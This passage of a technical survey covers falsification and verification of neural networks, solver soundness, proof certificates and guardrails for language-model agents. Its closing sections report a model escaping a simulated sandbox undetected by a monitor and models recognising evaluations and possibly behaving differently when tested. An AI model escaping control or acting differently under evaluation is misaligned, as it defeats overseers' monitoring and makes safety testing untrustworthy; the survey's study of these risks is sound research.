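| Magnet, tool's choice | 10 (27) | 3 (24) | 10 (142) | 10 (32) | – | 10 (236) |
| Magnet, fixed | 10 (158) | 10 (114) | 10 (40) | 10 (133) | 10 (113) | 10 (83) |
| Magnet with looser tolerance, tool's choice | – | 0 | 0 | 9 (236) | – | 0 |
| Magnet with looser tolerance, fixed | – | 4 (216) | 1 (305) | 5 (1,066) | 10 (160) | 0 |
| F16 ground collision | – | 10 (141) | 10 (33) | 10 (375.5) | – | 10 (125) |

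No results were reported for CRLFal, FalCAuN or FlexiFal on these benchmarks. Khandait and colleagues also note that the organisers' checking program did not confirm the results of ARIsTEO and ATheNA for the magnet.

The looser tolerance allows the magnet an error of 0.085 instead of 0.065 when the reference is 2. This small change made violations much harder to find. In the fixed format, ARIsTEO found a violation in every attempt with the stricter tolerance, but in only four attempts with the looser one.

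No tool entered in 2026 falsified the requirement for the steam condenser, whose controller is a recurrent network. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a 35-second run. FReaK, which did not enter in 2026, found a violation in all ten attempts in 2025, after 45.1 simulations on average, according to the comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues. FReaK learns an approximate linear model of the system and uses a solver to find the input with the lowest margin in that model.

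No tool tested on SB2, a synthetic benchmark, found a violation either. Its designers trained the model on traces that satisfy the requirement, and the competition results don't show whether any violations exist.

ATheNA's results depend partly on guidance that its developers wrote by hand after studying each model. The tool minimises a weighted average of the margin and a handwritten score. For the F16, the handwritten score has half the weight and favours a high initial roll angle and a low initial pitch angle. ATheNA needed a median of 33 simulations, about a quarter of the next best tool's median. For the magnet, the handwritten score has 80% of the weight and favours a low reference position at 20 seconds. This gave the best median with the fixed input format, but when the tools chose their own format, ATheNA needed about five times as many simulations as random sampling. Such guidance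 can help a lot, but it takes an engineer's time and may not suit a different input format.

### Why a search can miss a violation

When small changes to the input leave the margin unchanged, an optimiser can't use it to choose the next input. This happens with the transmission's requirements about staying in a new gear. The gear is a whole number, so the margin stays at fixed levels such as 0.5, and a slightly different throttle signal usually doesn't change it. For first and fourth gear, ATheNA's developers gave the margin no weight and relied on their handwritten score. In the fixed format, ATheNA needed a median of 31 simulations for first gear and 127 for fourth, while random sampling needed 16 and 42.

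Mixed units, which can make a single trace's margin misleading, also mislead the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues give the requirement that whenever the engine exceeds 4,000 revolutions per minute, the speed must exceed 20. At each moment, its margin is

max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20)

At 2,000 revolutions per minute and a speed of 60, the two terms are 2,000 and 40, so the margin is 2,000. Reducing the speed to 25 leaves the margin at 2,000, although a violation needs a low speed as well as a high engine speed. The optimiser can't use that progress to guide its search until the engine speed is very close to 4,000. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour makes the first term 60 times larger and the problem worse.

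To avoid comparing the two numbers, Zhang and colleagues work on one part of the formula at a time. They choose the part by how much recent searches have lowered its margin, relative to that part's own scale. With this method, changing the units had almost no effect on the results. ForeSee was designed with the same aim and uses a tree search to choose which parts of the formula to work on.

The search can also miss a violation because its input format excludes the inputs that cause it. If a car fails only when the driver releases the throttle for two seconds, even an exhaustive search of signals made of constant five-second pieces would not find the failure.

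In the competition, results depended heavily on the input format. For the first-gear requirement, Ψ-TaLiRo found no violation in ten attempts with smooth input curves. With constant pieces that can jump every five seconds, it found one in all ten attempts, with a median of eight simulations. Random sampling improved from one successful attempt to ten. On the third magnet requirement, none of the four tools that used their own format succeeded, while ARIsTEO, ATheNA and Ψ-TaLiRo succeeded in every attempt with the fixed format. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute their failures on two gear requirements to the flat margin, but they used Ψ-TaLiRo's smooth curves, so the format probably contributed.

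A finer format can represent more signals but gives the optimiser more numbers to choose. Over 50 seconds, replacing five-second pieces with half-second ones raises the count from 10 to 100 for each signal. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) tries coarse signals first and refines them during the search, based on the observation that coarse signals often cause a violation immediately or after only small changes.

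### What an empty search supports

If a search using random, independent samples finds no violation, it can still give a statistical upper bound on how common violations are. Suppose the limit on y in the two-input example were 0.49. The network would violate it when z lies between 0.49 and 0.51, which covers 1% of the input square. Each uniform sample misses this region with probability 0.99, so 300 independent samples all miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

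In general, let p be the probability that one random input violates the requirement. Then n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If none of them violates the requirement, the upper bound on p at 95% confidence is

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

For 300 samples, the bound is about 1%. The confidence level means that if p were above the bound, a search would have less than a 5% chance of finding no violations. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires about 3 million samples without a violation, or five weeks at one simulation per second. The bound never reaches zero, so it can't replace an UNSAT answer.

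The bound also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Suppose that in operation x₂ is always 0 and x₁ is spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55. The network's output then exceeds 0.49 on 20% of inputs, compared with 1% over the whole square.

A uniform distribution can be misleading, as the competition's speed limit shows. Ten attempts of 1,500 random simulations each, 15,000 in total, found no violation, so at 95% confidence fewer than 0.02% of uniformly drawn signals break the limit. Yet a driver can break it by holding the accelerator to the floor. A uniform sampler rarely produces that input because it draws each throttle value separately. The chance that four consecutive values exceed 95, for example, is about six in a million.

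The bound does not apply to inputs chosen by an optimiser, because each input depends on earlier results and the inputs are not drawn from a fixed distribution. In the two-input example, a gradient search may start in the flat half and evaluate the same point 1,500 times. Using n = 1,500 in the formula would then give an upper bound of 0.2% on the share of inputs that violate requirement A, although the true share is 10%. To get a valid bound, an engineer can draw new independent samples after the search and count only those.

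Part-X, another method within Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates the share of the input space that violates a requirement, using samples it chooses adaptively. It divides the input space into regions and fits a statistical model of the margin in each, so its bounds depend on how well those models fit. In the 2026 results, it gave an upper bound of zero for the F16, although three other tools and Ψ-TaLiRo's own Bayesian optimiser had found violations in every attempt. It also gave zero for a requirement on the line of five cars that it had falsified in nine out of ten attempts.

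## Checking a verdict before relying on it

A solver is a large program that may contain bugs, and the people who prepare its query and network file may make mistakes. A SAT answer normally comes with an input that anyone can test, but an UNSAT answer usually doesn't, so an engineer has to examine the solver, its arithmetic, the model of the system and the requirement.

### Replaying a counterexample

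A reported violation needs four checks:

1. Confirm that the input satisfies the query's input constraints exactly.
2. Run the deployed software on that input, on the deployed hardware, and ignore the output that the solver reported.
3. Compare the new output with the requirement in words.
4. Decide whether the input could occur in operation.

In the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, Kaulen and colleagues also judged every counterexample by its input alone, because some reported outputs were missing or differed from what ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, computed from the same input.

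If a tool reports a violation but supplies no input, the engineer should treat the answer as "unknown", because an over-approximation may have caused a false alarm.

For a closed loop, the engineer has to replay the whole trace by starting the original simulator in the trace's first state and letting the network choose every action. Running the network separately on each state would confirm its outputs but not the steps between states, and an over-approximate model of the environment may include steps that the real system can't take. Simulators also make numerical errors, so JuliaReach, like CORA, encloses such a run in computed sets, as Sasaki and colleagues report.

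Whether an input is realistic depends on the application. For example, the safeNLP benchmark tests networks that classify sentences for chatbots. Its designers turn a sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, do the same for misspelt and reworded versions, and take the smallest box that contains all these vectors. The network must classify every point in the box as positive. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

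If a counterexample is unrealistic, the network may still be unsafe on realistic inputs, because the solver stopped at the first violation it found. The engineer should narrow the input constraints to exclude the unrealistic inputs and run the query again.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found that some counterexamples violated the requirement on one machine but not on another. Rounding errors can differ between machines, and they determine the verdict when an output lies almost exactly on the limit. A solver can easily stop at such a point, because an output exactly on the limit satisfies a constraint such as y ≥ 0.5.

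Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the tools twice, once with strict replay and once with a tolerance of 0.000001 (1e-6) in checking the violation. The number of violations credited to each tool stayed the same, but five tools had more incorrect results with the tolerance:

| Tool | Incorrect, strict replay | Incorrect, with tolerance | Benchmark behind the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
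| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom |

A more lenient check counts more answers as errors because each counterexample it accepts contradicts every UNSAT answer to the same query. If strict replay rejects the counterexample, those UNSAT answers still count as correct. The error counts in the table also include reported violations without a valid counterexample, but the whole increase comes from UNSAT answers.

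On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which has 200 queries, NNV returned UNSAT on 190 and α,β-CROWN reported violations on 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19. With strict replay, both tools earned points for their answers, and NNV had the best score. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's answers counted as errors and its score fell from 100 to 0.

A tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. In the two-input example network, the output y never exceeds 0.5, so the requirement "y is at most 0.5" holds. With a tolerance of 0.000001, however, the input (0.5, 0) counts as a violation because its output, 0.5, is close enough to the forbidden range. A proof and a counterexample can then both appear correct because the tolerance has changed the requirement being checked.

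Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. The input must now satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output breaks the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalise another tool's UNSAT answer. This protects correct proofs that hold by a tiny margin, but it also protects false proofs when every known counterexample is borderline. The organisers also fixed the versions of the software that replays the inputs, which makes the results reproducible, although a different machine may still give a different verdict.

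An engineer with a borderline counterexample can search nearby for a clearer one. For requirement A, that y is at most 0.4, the input (0.5, 0) gives an output 0.1 above the limit, far more than rounding error could explain in such a small network. If the search finds no clearer violation, the requirement holds by a tiny margin at best, and the engineer should not rely on it.

### An empty search reported as a proof

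SobolBox returns UNSAT when its search finds no violation. On safeNLP, this led to hundreds of doubtful answers.

α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 safeNLP queries in 2025, 433 as UNSAT and 647 as SAT. SobolBox found only 215 violations but returned UNSAT at least 795 times. At least 362 of those answers therefore contradict α,β-CROWN. With strict replay, SobolBox had 21 incorrect results on this benchmark and a score of 64.4 out of 100. With the tolerance, it had 403 and a score of 0.

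Some of the 382 additional errors could be correct answers with a margin below one millionth, but hundreds of requirements on one benchmark are unlikely to hold so narrowly. SobolBox more likely missed violations in a 30-dimensional space. Before relying on an UNSAT answer, an engineer should therefore check that the tool's method can prove a requirement at all.

### Testing solvers on queries with known answers

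Running a second solver is a simple way to check an UNSAT answer. If the second solver finds a counterexample that passes replay, the first answer was wrong. Agreement between the solvers is weaker evidence, particularly if they share code. For example, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can both call the commercial optimiser Gurobi, so a fault in Gurobi could affect both.

Comparing solvers also fails when only one of them can decide a query. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 case in which Marabou returned UNSAT on every query in a vision transformer benchmark. No other tool could refute these answers, which later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

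Zhou and colleagues therefore built queries with hidden counterexamples. For each query, they chose a random point in the permitted region around an example and assigned it a wrong class. They then trained the network to misclassify that point while resisting gradient-based attacks elsewhere. They kept the wrong class's score margin small, because a large margin made the point easier to find. After training, they removed queries where the planted point had not become a counterexample or where a stronger attack found a violation.

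The benchmark contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes ordinary queries, so developers can't assume that every answer is SAT. It exposed bugs in the verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

The VNN-COMP version of SoundnessBench had 50 queries in 2025, all SAT. NeuralSAT returned UNSAT on 12 and CORA on 18. These 30 answers were wrong, yet both tools earned points for them under strict replay. Kaulen and colleagues suggest using the known answers directly in future, which would avoid this problem.

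The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas, some known to be satisfiable and the rest known to be unsatisfiable. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly. SobolBox answered 10 correctly and 33 incorrectly.

A perfect score on such a benchmark doesn't prove that a solver is sound. The solver may have found the violations by a quick search, without using the code that produces its proofs. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, therefore switched off these searches and ran nine SAT ReLU queries with a limit of five minutes each. On the three smallest networks, the results were:

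| Correct answer | α,β-CROWN, processor / GPU | PyRAT, processor / GPU | JET, processor and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | UNSAT / UNSAT | Timeout / UNSAT | SAT |
| UNSAT | Unknown / unknown | UNSAT / UNSAT | Timeout |
| SAT | UNSAT / unknown | Timeout / UNSAT | SAT |

JET, Tsao and Talbot's own solver, gave no wrong answers but timed out on the other seven queries. α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each returned false proofs on both satisfiable queries. α,β-CROWN ran with different settings from those it used in the competition, where it made no mistakes on this benchmark.

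Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding. The benchmark is especially sensitive to rounding because its query requires one network output to be at most 0, and that output is exactly 0 at every solution. If rounding raises a lower bound on the output from 0 to 0.00000001, the solver discards every solution. However, the experiment didn't separate rounding from other possible bugs.

Engineers can also test a solver's intermediate results. ACT, another competition tool, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that its internal values lie within the computed bounds. A value outside its bounds reveals an error even if the final verdict is right. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) automatically verify a solver's bounding rules for every possible network, where developers otherwise have to prove the rules by hand. A proof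 of the rules doesn't rule out errors elsewhere in the program.

### Rounding in the solver and in the network

Rounding can make an UNSAT answer wrong in two ways. The solver's rounding can make it produce a false proof about the exact, real-number network. Even if the proof is correct, rounding in the deployed network can produce outputs that the exact network never gives.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses a simple example to show that the order of operations can change a result. The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, subtracting first gives 1, but adding first gives 0 because the format has too few digits to store 2⁵³ + 1. A neuron may add hundreds of terms, in an order that can depend on the software or hardware. According to *TAO* (2025), the same network can give different outputs when this order changes, operations are merged or scheduling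 differs. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that bounding the outputs a network would have in exact arithmetic is therefore the wrong aim for a verifier.

JET deals with rounding in the solver. It stores each quantity as an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval contains the exact value. It also works backwards from the unsafe output to narrow the intervals, and splits the input ranges when this isn't enough. If a remaining piece is narrower than 0.000001 and still undecided, JET returns "unknown" unless it finds a counterexample elsewhere.

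PyRAT uses the same kind of rounding on an ordinary processor, but switching between rounding directions slows it down. Its GPU version relies on PyTorch, a machine learning library that doesn't let programs control the rounding direction. This may explain the difference between the two versions in the SAT ReLU test.

An engineer can also cover the deployed network by proving a stricter requirement. If each deployed output differs from the exact one by at most e, proving that the exact output is at most 0.6 − e guarantees that the deployed output is at most 0.6. The example network's exact output never exceeds 0.5, so any e up to 0.1 is acceptable. Finding a valid e is the difficult part, because it depends on the number format and the order of operations.

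Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can give a different answer. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. The output falls because adding 1 to the second input rounds the denominator up, which makes the quotient too small.

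Manino and colleagues collected 912 C programs, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct verdict for each program in advance, either from how they had built it or from exhaustive testing. Exhaustive testing is possible for a function of one 32-bit number because the function has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

Eight general-purpose software verifiers, run on these programs, gave correct answers for 11% of them on average and wrong answers for 3%, and left the rest undecided. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one network layer at a time, and giving them code for mathematical functions such as tanh barely helped. This approach is right to check the code that actually runs, but the tools are not yet reliable enough for whole networks.

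### Proof certificates

Some solvers also produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate program can check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) states that directly verifying a mature solver is close to infeasible. With a certificate, the user needs to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the solver.

Marabou's certificates contain a tree of case splits and a set of multipliers for each final case. The multipliers come from Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, the lemma guarantees that they can be multiplied by suitable numbers and added up to give a contradiction.

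The earlier proof of requirement B, that y = ReLU(z) − ReLU(2z − 1) is at most 0.6, split on the sign of z. Writing h₁ and h₂ for the two ReLUs, its steps with multipliers are:

```
Case z ≤ 0:
  h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≥ 0, so y ≤ 0

Case z ≥ 0:
  h₁ = z
  ½ × (h₂ ≥ 0) + ½ × (h₂ ≥ 2z − 1) gives h₂ ≥ z − ½
  so y ≤ ½
```

Both results contradict the violation y > 0.6. The certificate records the split at z = 0 and the multipliers, including the two halves. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every value of z and that the constraints come from the network and the query. It then repeats the multiplication and addition. It doesn't have to repeat the solver's search for the multipliers, which may have been long.

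*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one set of multipliers grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The checker uses exact fractions, so it needs no numerical tolerance. The total time can still be long because a proof may have many cases. Reluplex averaged 1,240 splits on the ACAS Xu requirement φ3, and a proof with that many splits has 1,241 final cases.

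Proof certificates can become extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that removes intermediate results the final proof doesn't need. The best version of this method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average, and checking time by 30% to 88%.

The checker must be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors of its own. Researchers have written another checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a language that allows them to prove the checker itself correct. According to *PICID* (2025), only one checker for neural network proofs has been proved correct. That checker does not support basic optimisations that solvers use, which limits it to small networks. The PICID solver instead produces certificates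 in Alethe, a standard format for logical solvers, so existing checkers can read them.

Certificates don't yet cover many of the methods that make solvers fast. For example, some solvers first replace the network with a simpler over-approximation, and existing certificates can't cover that step. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a certificate in two parts, one showing that the simpler network meets the requirement and the other that it over-approximates the original. The work was unfinished when the paper appeared. VNN-COMP doesn't require certificates, although Kaulen and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal.

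A valid certificate rules out errors in the solver and its arithmetic. It can't show that the deployed network rounds as assumed in the query, or that the query describes the right system and requirement.

### Checking the model and the requirement

An engineer can check the requirement with the tests for wrongly written queries, such as deleting the output constraint and confirming that the query becomes SAT. Checking the model requires comparing its assumptions, including how often the controller acts, with the real system.

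A benchmark in the 2026 ARCH competition shows how much this timing can matter. A neural network steers a pendulum towards upright, acting every 0.05 seconds. The pendulum's angle starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, and must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the system meets this requirement.

The fourth tool, immrax, found a violation. In a simulation that started from the largest angle and speed, the pendulum was still outside the permitted range after half a second. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the different verdict to immrax's assumption that feedback is continuous.

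A simpler system shows how both verdicts can be correct. Suppose a controller sets the rate of change of x to −x, and x starts at 1. With continuous feedback, x is e^(−0.5), or about 0.607, after half a second. If the controller updates its output only every 0.05 seconds, x falls by 5% in each interval and reaches 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599. The requirement "x is at most 0.6 after half a second" therefore holds for the sampled controller but fails for the continuous one.

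Replaying immrax's starting state with the sampled controller would reveal the mismatch, because the pendulum would meet the requirement. A mismatch is harder to detect if an engineer proves the simpler system safe with sampled control but deploys a controller that reacts continuously, because the proof comes with no counterexample to replay. The engineer then has to compare the control period in the model with the one in the deployed software.

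## Language models: what can be specified, searched and proved

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network takes the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Generating text is therefore a closed loop, and its trace is a sequence of tokens.

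The number of possible responses under a length limit is finite but far too large to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ sequences of 32 tokens. Tokens are chosen at random, and apart from rounding, the network gives every token a probability above zero, so the query "can the model produce this forbidden sentence?" is SAT for almost every model. It is usually more useful to ask how likely the sentence is.

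### Exact requirements and substitutes

A ban on a particular string is an exact requirement, because a program can search the response for that string. The ban is also a safety property, since no later token can remove the string once it appears.

Rules about the order of actions can be exact too. An agent is a language model that acts by writing tool calls, such as a database lookup or a payment, which a surrounding program carries out. In temporal logic, "no payment before approval" becomes:

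```
((not pay) until approve) or always (not pay)
```

The second part covers runs without an approval, because "until" requires the approval to come eventually. A usable rule must also compare the details of the calls, or an approval for one order would permit a payment for another.

Nobody has an exact definition of harmful advice. The same medical dose can be right for one reader and dangerous for another. Engineers therefore replace such requirements with a check that a program can compute. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use three checks that show how far the substitute can be from the intention:

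| Intention | What the program checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do not leak private data | Whether the response contains one of 3,294 listed email addresses | Any other private data |
| Do not write insecure code | Whether the code matches a list of insecure patterns | Flaws that fit no pattern |
| Do not write toxic text | Whether a trained classifier gives a toxicity score of 0.5 or more | Toxic text with a low score |

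When a classifier is used to define a safety requirement, any guarantee applies to the classifier's output. Suppose a verifier proves that the classifier would flag at most 1% of a model's responses to a prompt as harmful. If the classifier catches 80% of harmful responses, at most 1.25% of the responses are harmful. If it catches only 10%, up to 10% could be harmful. The proof doesn't establish the catch rate, which is estimated from labelled examples and may be lower for this model's responses. It is especially likely to be lower if developers trained the model to pass the same classifier, because that training also rewards harmful text that the classifier misses.

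### Proofs about sentences and transformers

The safeNLP benchmark is about classifying sentences, not generating text. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place similar sentences close together. A small classifier then uses the embedding to classify the sentence. *ANTONIO* (2023), a paper on creating such benchmarks, says that verifying both parts would be ideal but that the work has to focus on the classifier.

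Each safeNLP query covers a box around the embeddings of a sentence and its variants. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved about 40% of these requirements and refuted the rest.

A box of embeddings can include points that don't correspond to any sentence. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a question and its paraphrase were at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The smallest box around them is the unit square, which includes (1, 1), a point that may belong to no sentence or to one with a different meaning. With 30 numbers, as in safeNLP, a box has more than a billion corners, and most of them are probably far from the embedding of any sentence.

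An UNSAT answer covers every sentence whose embedding lies in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. Anyone who already has a paraphrase can run the classifier on it, so the proof is useful mainly for sentences that nobody has tried. Its value depends on how many of those sentences fall inside the box.

Choosing the size of the region is difficult. Image benchmarks often use a small region of equal width around each example. According to *ANTONIO*, doing the same for text is "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless" and gives no more assurance than measuring the classifier's accuracy. Very small regions contain almost no other sentences, but verifiers usually fail to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a large box. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes two compromises: shrinking a box until it excludes known sentences of the other class, and drawing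 several smaller boxes around clusters of sentences.

The transformers in the verification competition classify images. Their attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, are hard to bound because they multiply numbers that both depend on the input. For example, if both factors equal t, which lies between −1 and 1, their product t² lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the factors as independent and gives −1 to 1. Attention then applies an exponential function, so the computed range becomes 0.37 to 2.72, while the true range is 1 to 2.72. These errors build up from layer to layer.

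Even the best tool in the 2026 competition left over a third of the vision transformer queries undecided. Those networks have at most 76,000 parameters, whereas the smallest language model that Wadhwa and colleagues tested has 4 billion, over 50,000 times as many. Text also has no natural equivalent of a small range of pixel brightness, because tokens are discrete and none lies halfway between "yes" and "no".

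### Bounding the probability of a violation

BEAVER, the verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built, does not analyse the network's weights. It runs the network to get exact probabilities and explores the tree of possible responses:

1. Start with the empty response, which has probability 1.
2. Take the most probable unresolved sequence.
3. If it is incomplete, run the network once and divide its probability among all possible next tokens.
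4. If it is complete, apply the check and record its probability as passing or failing.
5. Return to step 2 until every unresolved sequence is less likely than a chosen tolerance, or the budget runs out.

The probability of passing is at least the total probability recorded as passing, and at most 1 minus the total probability recorded as failing. Both bounds hold after every step.

Suppose a reply must not contain a certain password. The first token is "No" with probability 0.6, "It" with 0.3 and "Maybe" with 0.1. After "No", the reply ends with probability 0.9. After "It", the next token is "is" with probability 0.8. After "It is", the next token is the password with probability 0.75.

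| Network run | Sequence extended | Passing | Failing | Bounds on passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "No" | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 to 1 |
| 3 | "It" | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 to 1 |
| 4 | "It is" | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.54 to 0.82 |

BEAVER can record a failure before the reply is complete because no later token can undo it. The procedure is a form of branch and bound that uses probability instead of the volume of an input region.

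Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request with instructions meant to provoke a violation. They called a prompt safe if the probability of passing was at least 0.9, and risky if it was lower. They left a prompt unclassified if the bounds on that probability did not show whether it was safe or risky.

| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
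|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt and ran the network at most 2,500 times. With the same budget, a verifier that sampled random responses and added up their probabilities identified only 34 risky toxicity prompts for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with BEAVER's 279. When the sampling verifier draws the same response again, it repeats every run for that response, which provides no new information.

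These bounds are sound but too wide for rare harms. "Safe" still allows one response in ten to fail. On the toxicity task, Llama-3.3-70B's average lower and upper bounds on the probability of passing were 0.022 and 0.237, so more than a fifth of the probability was unresolved. Responses in these two tasks were at most 32 tokens long. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 32-token response has a probability of about 3%, but a 500-token response has a probability of only about 10⁻²³. A search that resolves only sequences above a tolerance of 0.001 would stop long before the end of the 500-token response.

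Each result applies to one prompt, one set of weights, unmodified probabilities and a fixed length limit. To generalize beyond the 300 prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treated them as a random sample. They concluded with 95% confidence that each model was risky on at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the privacy task. This conclusion is statistical, although the verdict on each sampled prompt is proved.

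*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that searches for harmful text, using the network's internal values to choose branches likely to lead to it. The algorithm can establish a useful lower bound on the probability of harm even when that probability is extremely small. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that such a bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

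### Enforcing a rule on an agent's actions

Engineers can check each action an agent proposes before it happens, instead of proving that the agent never proposes a forbidden one. In Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. The checks take milliseconds and prevented over 90% of unsafe actions in tests with agents that run code.

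Agent-C, the system in Kamath, Zhang and colleagues' *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), is designed for rules about sequences. It works as follows:

1. Keep a trace of the agent's tool calls, their results and relevant facts from the tools' databases.
2. When the model writes a new call, add it provisionally to the trace.
3. Ask a general-purpose logical solver whether the extended trace still satisfies the rules.
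4. If it does, carry out the call.
5. If it does not, block the call and have the model write another, up to a set number of attempts.

In one test, a customer of an online shop asks to return a camera and gives an order number. The agent tries to look up the order. The rule requires that an earlier call identified the customer and that this customer owns the order. The trace contains no such call, so Agent-C blocks the lookup and guides the agent to identify the customer first. DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge the agent's behaviour, lets the agent reveal the order's details to the unidentified customer.

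Without a guardrail, agents using open-weight models followed the rules 38% of the time on average. Compliance was 74% with DynaGuard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% and the share of tasks completed within the rules from 71.8% to 75.2%. Kamath and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, so the AgentSpec result may partly reflect how well they wrote its rules.

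The 100% score alone means only that a search found no violation. The guarantee follows from the design by induction. The empty trace breaks no rule, and the checker never carries out a call that would break one, so no trace ever breaks a rule. This proof covers all runs of the agent and checker together, but it establishes nothing about the model itself, which may constantly propose forbidden calls and would make them if someone removed the checker.

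The proof also assumes that every action passes through the checker and that the databases are correct. It works only for safety properties, because the checker can only block actions. The checker can stop a payment, for example, but it can't ensure that the agent eventually issues a refund.

Many developers instead use a second language model as a monitor, which can judge behaviour that no exact rule covers but offers no such proof. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these monitors. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

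In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

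### Red-teaming and models that recognise a test

In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave. This is falsification, although a reviewer may need to confirm that a recorded failure was harmful. Red-teamers choose their inputs deliberately, so the statistical bound for a search that finds no failures rarely applies.

The bound has another weakness if a model can distinguish test inputs from real ones. The network is the same function in testing and in use, but if test inputs contain clues that it is being tested, it can respond safely to them and unsafely to real inputs. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless until deployment.

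In AISI's pre-release testing, according to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. This could weaken conclusions drawn from testing. If 3,000 independent tests find no violation, the violation rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. But if the model behaves differently whenever it considers that it might be in an evaluation, only about 120 of those runs would show its ordinary behaviour at that rate, and the bound would rise to about 2.5%. The higher bound also assumes that those 120 runs resemble real use.

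This is a pessimistic case, because a model can consider that it may be in a test without changing its behaviour. In Anthropic's own audit, an investigator examined the model's internal activity for evidence of an effect, and a judge model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

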